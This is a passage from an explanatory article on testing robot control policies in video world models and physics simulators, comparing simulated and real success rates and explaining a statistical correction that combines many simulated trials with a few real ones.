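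Redrawing a photograph takes much less work than rebuilding a simulated scene in a real studio, as *3DB* did, so Rosenzweig and colleagues could use thousands of pairs.

### Robot policies in generated worlds

Robotics researchers have recently produced much of the evidence on transfer because they have a strong reason to want simulated tests. Each real trial occupies a robot, and someone usually has to put the objects back afterwards. In this field, a policy is the model that controls the robot. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the corn on the plate" and chooses the next movements. (This differs from the policies that search a simulator's parameters.)

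A learned world model can replace the real robot and table in a test. The test starts from one real camera image. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy reacts to those frames. This repeats until a person or a vision-language model judges whether the robot completed the task. Errors can build up because each new frame depends on earlier generated ones.

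Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, first tested this idea using LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, in place of the real world. They ran the OpenVLA policy on four groups of tasks, then added increasing amounts of random noise to its movements.

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 91% | 69% |
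| OpenVLA, Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 47% | 16% |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| More noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Most noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model was trained partly on OpenVLA's movements, and it underestimated the policy's success. GPT-4o, which judged the videos, correctly identified 95% of the successes in real LIBERO videos, so its mistakes explain only a small part of the gap. The world model greatly overestimated the success of the noisy policies. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that it is more likely to generate false successes when the movements are unlike those in its training data.

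They report that the world model preserved the rankings, but this holds only within each half of the table, not between the halves. With the four groups of tasks weighted equally, OpenVLA succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. With slight noise, it succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the world model. The world model therefore ranked the noisy policy above the original. The 50% estimate has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be due to chance, but the 58-point difference in LIBERO should have been easy to detect.

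The later version of the project used results from real robots. Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, in *WorldGym*, compared three policies on 17 tasks, with ten real trials per policy and task. The overall success rates in *WorldGym* were close to the real ones:

| Policy | Real robot | World model |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The order is correct, but OpenVLA is so far ahead that almost any reasonable simulator would put it first. The other two are only 1.5 points apart in reality. With 170 trials each, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so these trials can't establish which of the two is better.

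The task-by-task correlation with real success was 0.78. This figure can also overstate a world model's accuracy. If it pools all 51 combinations of policy and task, OpenVLA's high scores on most tasks will produce a strong correlation even if the world model does not predict which tasks are hard for each policy. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran the test in five world models and calculated the correlation first over all 51 combinations, then separately over each policy's 17 tasks. The second calculation removes the differences between policies.

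The rerun used a newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which was checked against human labels on 48 videos of real robots. Such checks matter because a judge's errors look like errors of the world model. They also need many videos, since a judge that made no mistakes on 48 could still have a true error rate of up to 7.4%.

The world model in *WorldGym* needs only one starting image, so the researchers could create new tests by editing it. Adding distracting objects lowered OpenVLA's simulated success rate from 67.4% to 39.4% and Octo's from 23.8% to 4.1%. The comparison with real robots used unedited images, so it does not confirm these drops.

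### More policies and more real trials

*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared four policies of different designs on five tasks, with more than 1,000 real trials. Its world model is a video generator adapted with 1,400 recordings of real robots. The policy steers the generator with the internal numbers from which it computes the robot's movements, rather than with the movements themselves. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0, judges the generated videos.

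On three of the tasks, they also ran the policies in RoboTwin, a physics simulator with a model of the same robot. The table compares both methods with the real results.

| Task | World model: r | World model: MMRV | Physics simulator: r | Physics simulator: MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup | 0.958 | 0.000 | 0.328 | 0.332 |
| Strike a block | 0.887 | 0.133 | 0.442 | 0.266 |
| Hand over a block | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.465 | 0.187 |
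| Average | 0.942 | 0.044 | 0.411 | 0.261 |

The world model did better than the physics simulator on every task, but each correlation was calculated from only four policies. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The world model's correlation for striking a block is below this threshold, and the physics simulator's correlations are too uncertain to show how well it predicts real results.

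The method is also sensitive to how the policy's intended actions are represented in the generator's input. When Li and colleagues replaced the policy's internal numbers with a common way of compressing movements into codes, the correlation with real success fell from 0.939 to −0.862, so better policies tended to look worse. A developer would need real trials to discover this.

In one real test, a faulty policy suddenly raised both of the robot's arms, and the corresponding generated video turned into a mosaic. Li and colleagues propose treating such a breakdown as a warning of dangerous behaviour. A broken video probably means the policy's internal numbers are unlike those in training. But a safe new movement might also break the video, and a familiar movement can be dangerous when a person's hand is in the way.

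*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* addressed that kind of danger and included the largest number of real trials, more than 1,600. The eight policies were versions of one design for a two-armed robot. In ordinary scenes, the researchers compared real and simulated success on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with spelling mistakes or in another language. People judged the generated videos.

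The researchers also changed the scenes with an image editor and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would harm performance least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Across the conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. Comparing policies on unfamiliar objects was harder because every policy did badly.

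The simulator also found specific failures. In simulation, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to close it. The researchers repeated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same unsafe way. The published examples show that the method can find real dangers, but they don't show how often it raises false alarms.

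The known failures mostly involve contact. In one generated video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Small objects were especially difficult. Each episode lasted only eight seconds. Quevedo and colleagues saw similar faults, including an orange that disappeared.

*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports the closest agreement so far between simulated and real results. Its system, WorldArena, ran eight policies 4,188 times and compared the results with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The correlation was 0.989 for the scores and 0.970 for the ranks.

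The correlations in these studies describe different things, so they do not show which world model is best:

| Study | Policies | Real evidence | Correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldGym* | 3 | 510 trials | 0.78 | Success on individual tasks |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | Over 1,000 trials | 0.942 | Policies within a task, averaged over three tasks |
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 | Over 1,600 trials | 0.86 | Conditions for the best policy |
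| WorldArena | 8 | Real-robot leaderboard | 0.989 | Overall scores of policies |

Averaging over many trials removes much of the luck in individual results, so simulated and real scores usually correlate more strongly overall than on single tasks. A large difference between the best and worst policies also raises the correlation.

A high correlation may also not hold for the next policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank one that reaches new situations or benefits from a fault in the simulation. The noisy versions of OpenVLA illustrate the first problem. Developers usually simulate new policies, because there is little reason to simulate one that already has real results.

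### Why realistic video is not enough

Many papers evaluate world models by measuring how closely their video resembles real recordings. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this resemblance is weak evidence that a model can help choose between actions or policies. It objects to papers using these measures to support that stronger claim, but not to using them when the purpose is to make videos.

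A generated video can look right in nearly every pixel and still show a success where the real robot would have failed. For example, a gripper might close a centimetre to the left of a cup, and the video might then show the cup rising anyway. A blurry video in which the cup stays on the table would be more useful for predicting the real result.

Yu and colleagues explain the problem with two probabilities. A video model can learn

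P(future | past),

the futures that usually follow a given scene in its training data. Testing a policy requires

P(future | past, do(actions)),

the future that would follow if the robot carried out these particular actions. In recordings of competent robots, an arm that reaches for a cup nearly always lifts it. A model that has learned only this pattern will show clumsy policies succeeding too, which fits the inflated results for the noisy versions of OpenVLA. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that current designs have trouble learning what actions cause even when the training data include many failures.

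A world model can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, it predicts what follows a real recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts on generated frames, and the world model has to continue from its own earlier output. According to Yu and colleagues, many models look good in open-loop tests but deteriorate sharply in closed-loop tests, which are the ones that matter for evaluating a policy.

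Small errors in a world model become more serious during optimisation, because searching for the policy with the highest simulated success favours policies that exploit those errors. Worst-case search similarly favours images that a simulator draws or labels wrongly. A world model that ranks ordinary policies well can therefore still be a poor environment for improving them.

Yu and colleagues point out that earlier researchers who trained agents in learned environments found that accurate prediction of the next step is often a poor indicator of how well an agent will perform. A model with limited capacity may do better by being accurate only where accuracy affects the agent's decision.

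Some direct evidence supports the criticism. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared world models using paired real and generated trials and found that having the most photorealistic frames did not by itself make a model the best evaluator. Wang and colleagues' review of world models as simulators also describes models in which the same action has different visible effects at different times.

Visual quality can still help. In the street-scene experiment, the set with better images had a slightly higher correlation, though its masks were also different. Yu and colleagues accept that realism and usefulness may go together in some settings. They want researchers to test the link by trying different actions from the same starting situation and comparing the outcomes with reality. By that standard, the robot studies with real trials are much better evidence than video quality scores, at least for the policies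 they include.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Even a simulator with a known bias can help to estimate a success rate if the tester measures the bias and removes it. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. It works as follows:

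1. Choose many scenes at random from the conditions of interest.
2. Run the policy on n of them, again chosen at random, both in reality and in the simulator.
3. Run it on the other N scenes in the simulator only.
4. Calculate the average difference between real and simulated results on the paired scenes, and add it to the average of the simulated-only results.

With aᵢ and bᵢ for the real and simulated results as before, the estimate is

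Â = (1/N) × Σ bⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the N simulated-only scenes and the second over the n pairs. If the simulator is too pessimistic, the second term is positive and raises the estimate. On average, the simulator's bias cancels out exactly, however large it is.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 of 100 real trials, and the simulator predicts 60 successes on the same scenes. On 2,000 further scenes, simulated success is 55%. The estimate is

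55% + (70% − 60%) = 65%.

It is lower than the 70% from the real trials because the simulator indicates that those 100 scenes happened to be easier than usual.

This estimate is not automatically better than the 70%. Its variance is

Var(Â) = σ_b² / N + σ_d² / n,

where σ_b² is the variance of the simulated results and σ_d² is the variance of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ. The variance of the real average alone is σ_a² / n. When N is very large, the first term almost disappears, so the method saves real trials only if σ_d² < σ_a². Since

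σ_d² = σ_a² + σ_b² − 2r σ_a σ_b,

the condition is the same as

r > σ_b / (2σ_a).

If real and simulated results vary equally, the correlation between individual trials has to exceed 0.5. The next table shows three simulators that all predict 60 successes in the 100 paired scenes but differ in which scenes they get right.

| | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 60 | 55 | 50 |
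| Success only in reality | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Success only in the simulator | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Failure in both | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Corrected estimate | 65% ± 6.3 | 65% ± 8.8 | 65% ± 10.8 |
| Real trials that would give the same precision | 205 | 104 | 69 |

The 100 real trials alone give an estimate of 70% ± 9.0 points. Adding Simulator X makes the estimate as precise as about 205 real trials would. Simulator Y agrees with reality in 80% of scenes but barely improves precision, and Simulator Z makes the estimate less precise than the real trials alone. The gain in precision depends on how well a simulator predicts individual results, not on its bias, which is 10 points for all three.

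More simulated trials cannot reduce the uncertainty below σ_d / √n, because the simulator's bias is estimated from only n pairs. With 100 pairs, Simulator X would give an interval of ± 5.9 points even if the number of simulated trials were unlimited.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a real robot arm and a physics simulator. They used two policies, one trained to put a tomato on a plate and the other to put seven kinds of object in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single picture. They gave full marks for completing the task and partial marks for only grasping the object.

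In the tomato policy's test, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Each calculation used 60 objects with paired results, and each real score was an average over five starting positions. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval by 14.4%, from 0.187 to 0.16. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, this reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. In the second policy's test, which used four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in real trials was over 20%.

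The method did not help when the researchers left out the hardest of the four positions. The second policy then did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences. The correlation was −0.05, and the differences between real and simulated results varied more than the real results did. So the same policy and simulator can pass or fail the condition depending on which scenes are in the test.

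The researchers raised the correlation in two ways. The policy makes some random choices, so they gave it the same random seed in reality and in the simulator. They also ran the simulator from 20 slightly different starting points for each real starting point and averaged the results, because a real robot may succeed and then fail from almost the same position, and a single simulated run can't predict which will happen.

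The statistical guarantee assumes that the paired and additional scenes come from the same distribution. This was only roughly true, because the extra objects came from other collections of 3D models. Badithela and colleagues removed those with no counterpart among the real objects, but if the rest were still easier to pick up, the corrected estimate would be too high and the confidence interval would not account for this error. Choosing the paired objects at random from the full collection would solve this, but it would require a real copy of every object.

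Another approach gives less weight to a poor simulator by multiplying all the simulated results by a number λ. The estimate stays unbiased, and with the best λ, σ_d² equals σ_a²(1 − r²) when N is large. Simulator Z would then help a little instead of hurting. But the tester has to estimate λ from the same few pairs. In experiments where one simulator setting stood in for reality, Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from a related method could miss the true value too often, especially as the number of simulated trials grew. Their main method avoids this risk but may waste effort on a simulator that fails the condition, so it makes sense to check the first pairs before running thousands of simulations.

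*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction for robots that perform delicate tasks. Its simulated scenes come from 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a real scene from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. A closer match to the real scene should help if it improves predictions of individual trials.

We can't tell from the published correlations whether world models would meet the condition. Any of the three simulators in the table could produce a correlation of 0.94 between the simulated and real success rates of four policies, because each rate is an average over many trials. To find out, researchers would have to compare individual simulated and real trials that start from the same image. Badithela and colleagues recommend doing this for video world models, which are much quicker to set up for a new scene than physics simulators.

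The correction also applies only to one policy and one set of conditions. A new version of the policy may fail in different situations, so the tester needs new pairs to measure the bias again. Since the method corrects only an average, a developer who wants to know whether a particular simulated failure is real still has to repeat that scene with the robot.
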